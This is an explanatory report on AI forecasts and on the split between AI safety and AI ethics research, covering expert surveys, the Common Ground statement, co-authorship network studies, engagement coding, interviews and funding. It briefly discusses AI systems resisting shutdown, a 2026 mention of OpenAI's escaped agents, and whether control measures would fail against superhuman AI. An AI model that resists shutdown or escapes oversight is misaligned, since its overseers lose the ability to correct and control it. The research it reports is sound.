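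Large disagreements remain. A quarter of the experts put the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

Panellists have often underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although on a set of only 15 problems. In the same survey, experts with similar forecasts gave very different reasons. Some thought the data-centre boom was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enormous revenue soon.

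The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as human labour.

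The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI. Assuming it happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. In 2022 the two groups were far apart on the risk of extinction from AI, but their expectations about AGI are now almost the same.

The institute had also asked in mid-2025 how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. It asked the same people again in 2026.

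| Average expected level of importance by 2040 | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between them. Both groups now expect AI to be roughly a Level 8 technology, meaning a technology of the century, like electricity. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to affect the United States positively over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

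These forecasts may be going out of date again. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. During the survey, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes, up from a best of one and a half hours when the survey opened. By late 2026, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

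### Two opposed forecasts and a joint statement

Two publications from April 2025 became shorthand for opposite views of the future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI systems that take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change, as with electricity or the internet. Narayanan also co-wrote the paper on the expert panel.

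That July, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where participants tried and failed to find near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. The 2023 study had similarly found few useful cruxes before 2030. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September, has a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Two months later, they joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in signing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement that Carlini had drafted and Asterisk published.

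Much of the agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning systems that learn, adapt and cooperate at least as well as the best humans and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Everyone agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concede less on the second point than it seems, because they don't expect strong AGI so soon. They say its arrival would mean their view had failed.

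The signatories also agreed on some predictions. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected AI to match experts soon on most existing benchmarks, but thought it might still fail in 2029 at ordinary jobs such as booking a flight. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. AI systems had found proofs of several famous open problems by the end of 2026, so that prediction was too cautious, at least for mathematics, even though opponents had agreed on it.

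Their policy agreements are more substantial:

- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, outside auditors should examine their models, and the law should protect whistleblowers better.
- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the companies are doing.
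- A rapid, secret acceleration of AI capabilities inside a company would be dangerous.

Both sides also regard alignment as unsolved and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Critics worried about current products and people who fear extinction could both support almost all of this.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens after the next few years. At the time of the statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the same forecasting project, reports slightly shorter timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can develop strong AGI inside a laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, which limits the pace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

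This disagreement also affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other ways of controlling AI can provide much of the protection if alignment is imperfect. *AI 2027* accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail against a superhuman one, so in its view alignment has to succeed first. The signatories said they were still working together on measurements that would show in advance which of the two futures is coming.

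## Who writes with whom, and who engages with whom

Opponents can write together, as the forecasters who signed the *Common Ground* statement did. Two recent studies used published papers to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. One counted co-authorships, and the other examined whether authors discuss the other field at all.

### Six researchers and six links

A co-authorship network is a diagram in which each researcher is a dot and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. In a made-up example, three safety researchers, Ida, Jon and Kim, wrote one paper together, which creates three lines. On the ethics side, Lea wrote a paper with Max, and Max wrote another with Nia. Kim also wrote a paper with Lea. The network has six lines, and five of them join people from the same side.

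Homophily, the share of links inside a group, is therefore 5/6, or 83%. Three of the four links involving a safety researcher stay within safety (75%), and two of the three involving an ethics researcher stay within ethics (67%). Both figures are lower than the overall one because the link between Kim and Lea, the only one that crosses groups, is counted in both sides' totals.

To estimate how much homophily chance would produce, researchers use a null model, a randomly reshuffled version of the network. One method, label shuffling, keeps the six links in place and assigns three "safety" and three "ethics" labels at random. Any two people then get the same label 40% of the time, so the average homophily is 40%. Two of the 20 possible assignments put five of the six links inside a group, so chance alone would produce 83% homophily one time in ten, and a network of six people is very weak evidence.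 In a network of thousands, shuffled results stay close to the average, so a large gap between the observed homophily and that average is stronger evidence that the pattern isn't due to chance.

Another null model, called rewiring, keeps the number of links each person has but changes whom they are linked to.

### What Roytburg and Miller measured

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller first posted *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* in December 2025. They gathered 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 venues: four general AI conferences, five venues for language research, and three that specialise in ethics, fairness or security. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to judge whether each matching paper was mainly about AI safety or AI ethics.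 That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller labelled papers pure safety if they matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if they matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers. The author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
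| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% |
| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. As in the example of Ida and her colleagues, the overall figure is higher than the other two because a link between the sides counts in both sides' figures but only once in the overall figure. For every link between the sides, 73.5% implies 2.77 links within safety and 68.2% implies 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links are internal, or 83.1%.

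They also report that this figure is far beyond chance under both null models, but they don't publish the homophily of the reshuffled networks. Based on the numbers above, safety researchers hold about 55% of the link ends, so random mixing would give a homophily of roughly 51% (0.55² + 0.45²). Researchers in these venues write mostly with people from their own side.

### Why 83% overstates the separation

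The calculation has only two groups, although half the authors in the network are mixed. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but that can't be right under their own labels. If the paper Kim wrote with Lea matched a safety keyword, Lea is no longer purely an ethics researcher. If it matched only ethics keywords, Kim is no longer purely a safety researcher. Pure authors from opposite sides therefore can't share a paper, and a network of only pure authors would have a homophily of exactly 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned mixed authors to one side or the other, presumably the one they had written about more, but they don't explain how.

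Taking labels from papers also raises measured homophily, because co-authors get their labels partly from the same papers. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each researcher gets the label of the majority. Ida and Jon share one paper, which is about safety. Each needs at least one safety paper among their other two to get the safety label, which has a 75% chance of happening. They therefore end up with the same label 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though neither cares what the other works on. Shuffling the labels in a large network would give 50%, so a study that compared the real labels with shuffled ones would suggest a preference that doesn't exist.

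Label shuffling works better for traits that don't depend on what people write, such as race. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) uses it to study demographic homophily among computer scientists.

Specialisation inflates the figure too. Similarly, if one subject has mostly male researchers and another mostly female ones, co-authors will often share a gender even if nobody chose a colleague for that reason. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2019) corrects for this with a null model that keeps the proportion of men and women in each field fixed. An equivalent test for AI would shuffle labels only among people in the same specialism, which Roytburg and Miller did not do.

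Large teams also distort co-authorship networks, since one paper with ten authors creates 45 links. *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation* (2026) notes that many of the triangles in its network of economists each come from a single paper by three people, not from three separate collaborations. For this sort of reason, *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) discusses measures that treat a group as a whole rather than as a set of pairs.

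Counting 51% of established authors as mixed, because they have written on both sides, may overstate how easily people move between the two communities. The safety keywords include "explainability", "testing" and "honesty", and the ethics keywords include "transparency", "copyright" and "AI in healthcare". Somebody who builds explainable software for hospitals could count as mixed without having any interest in either community.

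### Five steps apart

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many steps apart researchers are. In the imaginary network, Ida is four steps from Nia, by way of Kim, Lea and Max. In the real one, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other. When the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is 21.5%, so the real network has about a fifth fewer such pairs than expected by chance.

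Pairs from the same side make this look less like a wall.

| Within | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another randomly chosen ethics researcher. The safety network is denser than the ethics network. At seven steps, the share of mixed pairs that are connected differs from the average for same-side pairs by one percentage point, which could be chance.

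The finding that has travelled furthest is about bridges. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two sides, which sounds as if a few diplomats hold the fields together. But they also lie on 86.4% of those paths when the labels are random, and on 77.0% in the rewired networks. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific people have a great many co-authors, and very little of it has to do with safety or ethics. (The abstract attributes the bridging to 5% of papers, but the table behind it counts authors.)

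bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, a commentary on the study, claims that removing the top 1% of bridging authors leaves the two communities "completely disconnected". That misreads the table. After the 100 best-connected authors are gone, what falls to zero is the share of paths that run through the top 1%. The same share falls to zero in the shuffled networks, and the top 5% still carry 81.8% of the paths in the real one, so paths clearly remain.

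bradleclerc is more persuasive about money. Safety research depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, which by that account supplied about 60% of the field's outside funding in 2024, while ethics research draws on universities, governments and progressive foundations. A researcher who wants to use interpretability tools to study racial bias may be too concerned with justice for one set of funders and too technical for the other. That could well discourage joint papers, but nobody has tested it against the co-authorship data, which contain no information about grants.

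*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) wrongly cites Roytburg and Miller for high "citation homophily", meaning that each side mostly cites itself. Roytburg and Miller didn't measure citations, which they consider a noisy signal of intellectual influence. They measured co-authorship, and a safety researcher who never writes with anyone from FAccT may still read its papers every year.

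### How unified is safety?

AI safety and AI ethics can be two divided communities only if each is a community. Some doctoral students in social science tested this for AI safety by mapping the people who wrote 200 influential papers in the field from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors, who worked at 363 institutions, belonged to a single connected network.

Fewer than 10% of the authors in that network had more than one affiliation across their papers, but this group made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the shortest paths between others. Most of the group had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any university, but they were more inward-looking and less central. The students compare the field to a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and computing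 power while staying independent. Safety research therefore depends on a few go-betweens for its internal connections as well as for its links to ethics.

The students chose the papers by hand from reading lists and the work of prominent researchers, and famous papers are more likely than obscure ones to share authors. Readers of their draft pointed out that 200 papers is a small sample, and that one fellowship programme alone had contributed to about 185.

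A larger and less selective sample, however, suggests that most people who now publish on AI safety at three major machine-learning conferences come from outside the network of institutes and donors that critics mean by "AI safety". A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at these conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 and labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. Their share of accepted papers grew from 0.3% to 8.3% over that period. Only about 600 of the safety papers showed a link to a known safety organisation or funder, and that proportion fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026.

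Safety research also varies in subject matter. *AI Safety for Everyone* mapped the vocabulary of peer-reviewed safety research and found four clusters of terms. The largest was about people and society, with words such as "trust" and "accountability" that would also fit in at an ethics conference. Another reflected growing attention to cybersecurity.

Where the border between safety and ethics falls depends on how each study classifies papers. Roytburg and Miller's keyword list includes explainability under safety. The classifier of conference papers puts it in a category separate from both safety and ethics. In the study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, an explainability paper would count as ethics if it had appeared at FAccT.

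### Four ways to treat the other field

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh first posted *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* in March 2026, and the October 2026 version covers 3,555 papers. The ethics papers are everything published at AIES and FAccT since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh began with 383 papers collected for *AI Safety for Everyone* and added papers from individual researchers and from 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

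A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. Sharing a topic did not count, so an ethics paper about alignment scored 1 unless it addressed what safety researchers think. Integration measures how far the paper brings the concerns of both fields together. A polemic against the other side would score high on engagement and low on integration. Combining high and low scores on the two scales gives four modes. The counts below for the three rarer modes are calculated from the percentages in the study.

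| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers, and only 32 are confrontational. The war between the camps is almost invisible in the research literature.

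Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields, but a paper could also score low because those tensions are irrelevant to its topic. Someone who proposes a better way to measure bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss superintelligence. We can't tell whether 95.4% is a sign of estrangement or normal for specialised papers without knowing how often papers in other neighbouring fields, such as cryptography and network security, discuss each other's priorities.

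Confrontational papers make up 1.48% of ethics papers (26) and 0.34% of safety papers (6). If the two fields were equally confrontational, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 tries. Among papers that engage directly with the other field, more than half of those from ethics (26 of 47) are confrontational, compared with about one in seven from safety (6 of 44). This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mostly from ethics.

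Some of the gap has innocent explanations. FAccT routinely publishes criticism of powerful institutions, whereas a company is unlikely to publish an attack on anyone on its own website. AIES has also published safety researchers since its first meeting, so some of its papers classed as "ethics" are by safety researchers. And a safety researcher who thinks fairness research is trivial can leave it out of a paper, which then counts as disengaged.

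"Radical confrontation" may also be too strong a name for some of the 32. A calm philosophical paper that rejects the case for existential risk and takes nothing from safety research would fall into the same category as a tirade.

The classification is only moderately reliable. In a human check of 272 papers, Cohen's kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, rising to 0.68 and 0.62 after a review. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two judges who each called 95% of papers disengaged at random would still agree on about 90% of them. The figures from before the review are probably the better guide to how clear the categories are, since people who reconsider a disagreement have usually seen the other answer.

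Classification errors matter most for the rare modes. If just 1% of the papers the model labeled disengaged were really confrontational, the true number of confrontational papers would be 66 instead of 32. Errors of that size would make the exact counts wrong, but it would still be true that nearly all papers ignore the other field.

### The same problems, studied apart

Papers that don't engage with the other field can still address its problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies for each field, and one of them read every paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three categories from the lists. Among disengaged papers, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety lists, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics lists.

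The fields often approach a shared problem from different directions:

- **Interpretability.** An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can act on. A safety researcher may want to see inside the model in order to monitor or control it.
- **Data transparency.** Ethics papers ask where training data came from and whether anybody had the right to use it. Safety papers ask what the model memorised from it and how that affects its abilities.
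- **Governance.** Ethics papers tend to treat rules as a way to decide who is liable. Safety papers more often want rules that keep a system technically reliable.

The largest overlap concerns evaluation. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three quarters of those from each field discuss whether tests of AI systems show what people think they show. One ethics paper argues that many benchmarks never define what they measure. A safety paper finds that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only detect the word "not".

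Other problems arise only because both fields are at work. Techniques that make a chatbot less toxic can bias it against marginalised groups, so a safeguard from one field can cause a harm that concerns the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic research on such conflicts.

Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields discuss public oversight, such as independent audits. Among ethics papers, one of the 21 that bridge the fields discusses it, compared with seven of the 26 confrontational ones. So some of the people who would have the most to say to safety researchers about auditing companies are among their critics. Papers that engage with the other field mention discrimination more often than disengaged papers do but propose methods for reducing it less often, though the sample is too small to be sure of either difference.

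In the same 163 papers, a language model recorded 1,254 instances of an author discussing a risk or remedy. The author endorsed it in 71% of cases, accepted it with reservations in 26%, and rejected it in only 1.4%. Nobody has checked this coding against a human reader's. If it is roughly right, authors who discuss both fields endorse risks and remedies far more often than they reject them.

The two literatures also seem to be growing more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each abstract into numbers that represent its meaning and found that the average similarity between the fields has risen, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. They warn that some of the increase may come from researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

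### Beyond the printed page

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their network shows which people have not written together, but the reason could be distrust, a lack of shared funding, different training, or never having met. Joint papers are also hard to interpret, since colleagues sometimes write together because a grant requires it.

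Hostility is even harder to see, because reviewers and editors remove insults and authors know that their opponents may referee their next submission. Much of the quarrel of 2023 took place in tweets, open letters and newspaper interviews, which neither study covers. Both also leave out blog posts, although much safety research first appears on forums such as LessWrong. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by Gebru and Torres, is probably the best-known academic attack on the ideas behind AI safety, but it appeared in a journal and so falls outside an ethics sample that consists only of AIES and FAccT papers.

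Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of confrontation, but that their data can't show this. They decided not to study the communities themselves because that would take sociological and anthropological fieldwork.

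## Interviews and fieldwork inside the communities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did no fieldwork, but a few other researchers have, mostly among people in AI safety. Interviews can show why people chose a field, whom they resent and where their loyalties lie, which a list of co-authors can't. But interviewers usually speak to small groups of volunteers, so their findings can't show how common those feelings are.

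### How safety became a community

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed kept noticing a tightly knit group at AI events whose members shared an interest in effective altruism and AGI. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried began putting large sums into their causes, and Ahmed wanted to know what effect the money would have. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her co-authors why the work would matter if the community dissolved within a year. The community kept growing after Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt.

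In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

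Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk, and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted on the same forums. No single step requires much commitment, but by the end one community has shaped the student's friends, reading and career.

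Newcomers also learn on the forums what counts as a good argument. *From paperclips to bombs* reports that LessWrong moderators check every newcomer's first contribution, and that readers then vote posts up or down. In a survey of the site, about 64% of members endorsed consequentialism, the view that an action is right or wrong because of its results. Someone who thinks justice matters apart from results, as many ethics researchers do, would face an unsympathetic audience there.

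A defence of forecasting research on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* claims that forecasts about AI play "a huge role" in individual career decisions. A student who believes that AGI is five years away has good reason to skip a doctorate, so an estimate that nobody can check yet can affect who enters the field and what training they have.

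Money brought in people who didn't share the beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that Bankman-Fried's fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors thought of it as just another grant. She also met people in effective altruist merchandise who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Her accounts suggest that attending events or accepting grants isn't a reliable sign of what people believe.

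Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. The pilot also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that alignment papers have weaker standards of evidence than other AI papers.

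### Objections to the study

Ahmed's team chose places where committed members gather. This is a sensible way to study how a community sustains itself, but it provides little evidence of how many safety researchers belong to it. In the conference count described earlier, most safety papers had no apparent link to a known safety organisation or funder.

The team's definition has a similar effect. Ahmed and colleagues write that safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". *What Is AI Safety?* quotes this as an example of defining the field by catastrophe, which it describes as unfortunate. A researcher who starts from that definition will find a community that worries about catastrophe, because the definition excludes people who test today's chatbots for dangerous medical advice.

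The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, alongside Gebru and Torres's attack on the ideologies behind AGI. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often found its papers too negative about the community or too sweeping. The editors thought computer scientists were discouraging criticism, and had contributors review one another's work in a process meant to be "supportive". Metcalf may be right about the earlier reviewers, but contributors who share a complaint are less likely to notice when a colleague overstates it.

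The people under study hardly responded. When somebody posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the post drew three comments, none of which discussed the argument, and one reader couldn't find the main point.

### What AI researchers told Vael Gates in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers from outside the safety community about its central arguments. Of these, 92 were chosen from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which published an early batch, describes paid Zoom conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, later drew on the interviews.

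Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were split on both. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the first argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 called it both.

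These were the commonest objections to the first argument:

- Engineers will solve such problems in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans are badly aligned with one another too, and the world copes.
- Developers will test systems and fix them before release.
- Nobody will give a system a goal that causes the problem.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Researchers mostly answered the second argument by saying that designers would avoid creating the incentive, or that people or other AIs would monitor the system. LeCun said much the same in 2026 about OpenAI's escaped agents.

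These arguments differ from the distraction argument because they express confidence in engineers, while ethics researchers tend to distrust the companies that employ those engineers. Seventeen people did say they worried more about misuse of AI. But Gates's data don't suggest that researchers on present harms were the main sceptics. Over 80% of those in a broad category that included fairness, privacy and security called the first argument valid at some point, compared with under half of those in computer vision. The broad category also included some long-term safety researchers, who probably raised its figure.

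The counts are rough. One person, who could see who had given each answer, did most of the sorting into categories, and Gates sometimes skipped questions that seemed likely to annoy an interviewee. The project also received money from a group that wanted to build up the safety field, and its analysis ended with advice for people trying to do so.

Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results look more hopeful than those of the forecasting tournament, where months of argument changed little. But a "lasting effect" may be small, and the researchers were reporting it to the project that had tried to interest them. Many were also new to the subject, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment, whereas the forecasters had already committed to an estimate.

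The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Three quarters of the researchers thought advanced AI would come eventually, but 40% of those thought it was 50 to 200 years away. By August and September 2025, interviewers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were asking current and former staff of leading AI companies whether AI would take over AI research.

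### What experts said in 2026 about working together

For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on the safety or ethics of AI and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited most participants through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two fields together. The interviewees included six technical researchers, five sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting, four governance specialists and two people who work on ethical theory. Fourteen were academics, seven of them students, and only one worked in industry.

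The study was about "human research", or collecting data directly from people through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. Differences in method turned out to explain much of the divide between the fields. One interviewee said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". Another complained about colleagues who invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat the score as a measure of goodness. A third, a technical researcher, suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers.

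In the survey, respondents rated how useful various methods would be for studying four risks, including human extinction. For a serious risk that already exists, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points higher than methods that don't. For a serious future risk, such as extinction, the gap fell to 0.41. Among technical researchers, the gap was 0.32 points smaller throughout, so it was only 0.09 for a risk like extinction. Technical researchers therefore saw little advantage in methods that involve people for studying serious future risks, even though the two groups broadly agreed on how severe the four risks were.

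Technical researchers also worked across disciplines less often than the sociotechnical and governance groups did. Bo and colleagues connect this with AI safety, but they did not classify people as safety or ethics researchers, and a technical researcher could be working on an ethics problem such as measuring fairness.

Some reasons for avoiding human research had little to do with evidence. A woman in a theoretical group feared that colleagues would think she was there only to do "'woman' research". A doctoral student whose supervisor wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI was trying to "shoehorn in" social questions while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Readers can't see this from papers, since the finished thesis will look as if the student chose the topic freely.

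Cooperation already happens, though unevenly. Of the 93 people surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area. Technical and governance researchers both like "uplift" studies, randomised experiments that measure how much an AI system improves what people can do. A policy manager at a nonprofit pays for student fellowships at universities, which have the ethics boards that such studies need. The joint conference brought the communities together, but one interviewee thought that its attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year", and another felt that safety still dominated because "the safety groups have money and presence".

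These 17 people volunteered, and the study acknowledges that they were probably keener on human research than most. People who see no point in talking to the other field would be less likely to attend a joint conference or agree to the interview. The fields are therefore probably further apart than these interviews suggest, but the reasons people gave for the distance are still informative.

### Who pays, and what it does

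Open Philanthropy and, briefly, Bankman-Fried's fund have given grants for safety research, and AI companies support it too, running large safety teams of their own. Ethics research relies more on universities, governments and foundations. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that work centred on AGI receives far more money than work on the everyday harms of AI, but she gave no figures. A fair comparison would be difficult because ordinary university salaries probably pay for much of the research on fairness and privacy.

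Interviewees were more specific about how money affects their choice of problems. A sociotechnical researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. A technical researcher abandoned a planned study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000, after losing a major grant. When asked what held back their research on people, the 93 experts rated lack of time highest and lack of funding second, and neither rating differed significantly between disciplines. Calls for proposals also push researchers toward technical work. Bo and colleagues cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of Britain's AI Security Institute, both aimed mainly at such work. However, one interviewee who reviews grant applications said funders were starting to include social research.

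Critics of the AI safety field also think that corporate money steers AI research as a whole. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that companies shape the field because their laboratories dominate prestigious conferences and only they can afford to build the largest systems. A safety researcher outside the companies could make the same complaint. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, published a reply from a lawyer who worried about projects designed around a funder's targets, such as moving a certain number of people into full-time safety work.

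Money also affects alliances. Ahmed and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She contrasted this with the disclosures people expect when the tobacco industry pays for research. Hiding these links gives critics a reason to distrust the next project, which gives its organisers a reason to hide them again. One of Bo's technical interviewees thought that the safety community, in turn, looked down on work from traditional universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that safety researchers, by building their own institutions, may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems.

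None of these interviews shows that money caused the divide. In *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson calls it simplistic to blame financial interests alone, though she says they contributed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is an open question whether particular funders encourage researchers to attack the other field instead of working with it. Answering it would require grant records as well as interviews.

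### The missing study of AI ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that "equivalent scholarly analysis of [AI ethics] is lacking". Ahmed's team deliberately left out the ethics community, and their companion project, announced by Princeton CITP, was about the daily work of alignment researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 safety experts what big mistakes their own community had made. Nobody seems to have published a study that asks ethics researchers the same question about theirs.

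The evidence is therefore lopsided. The AI ethics community probably has its own reading lists, patrons and unwelcome opinions, but readers can learn more about the AI safety community's student groups, voting systems and merchandise. They might conclude that the ethics community produces research but, unlike the safety community, has no culture.

In the conversation with Hendrix, Jenna Burrell, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Metcalf and places herself roughly in the AI ethics community, said that "optimism has become a dirty word" there because people use it to shut down criticism. She had started the issue by asking around for papers on power that hadn't found a publisher. Like the LessWrong moderators, she and Metcalf were deciding which arguments deserved attention, and they too believed that the usual reviewers were misjudging them.

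An ethnographer could ask at FAccT what Ahmed asked about the forums: how newcomers arrive, who pays for them, what persuades people, and what happens to someone who says that extinction is a serious risk. People who have changed sides would also be worth interviewing. Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movements that the TESCREAL paper criticises, much of it working on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics. Someone like that knows both communities from the inside, but also has reasons to judge the one they left harshly.

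## Experiments on whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

One of the main grievances between the two communities is the argument that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, and *Nature*'s 2023 editorial made it famous. It is a causal claim, so researchers can test it without asking people which community they side with.

### The argument step by step

The argument has three steps:

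1. The attention, money and political will available for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Warnings of extinction take a larger share of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.

Blake Richards and his co-authors wrote in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender applied the argument to governments in Scientific American, writing that reports from AI companies "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

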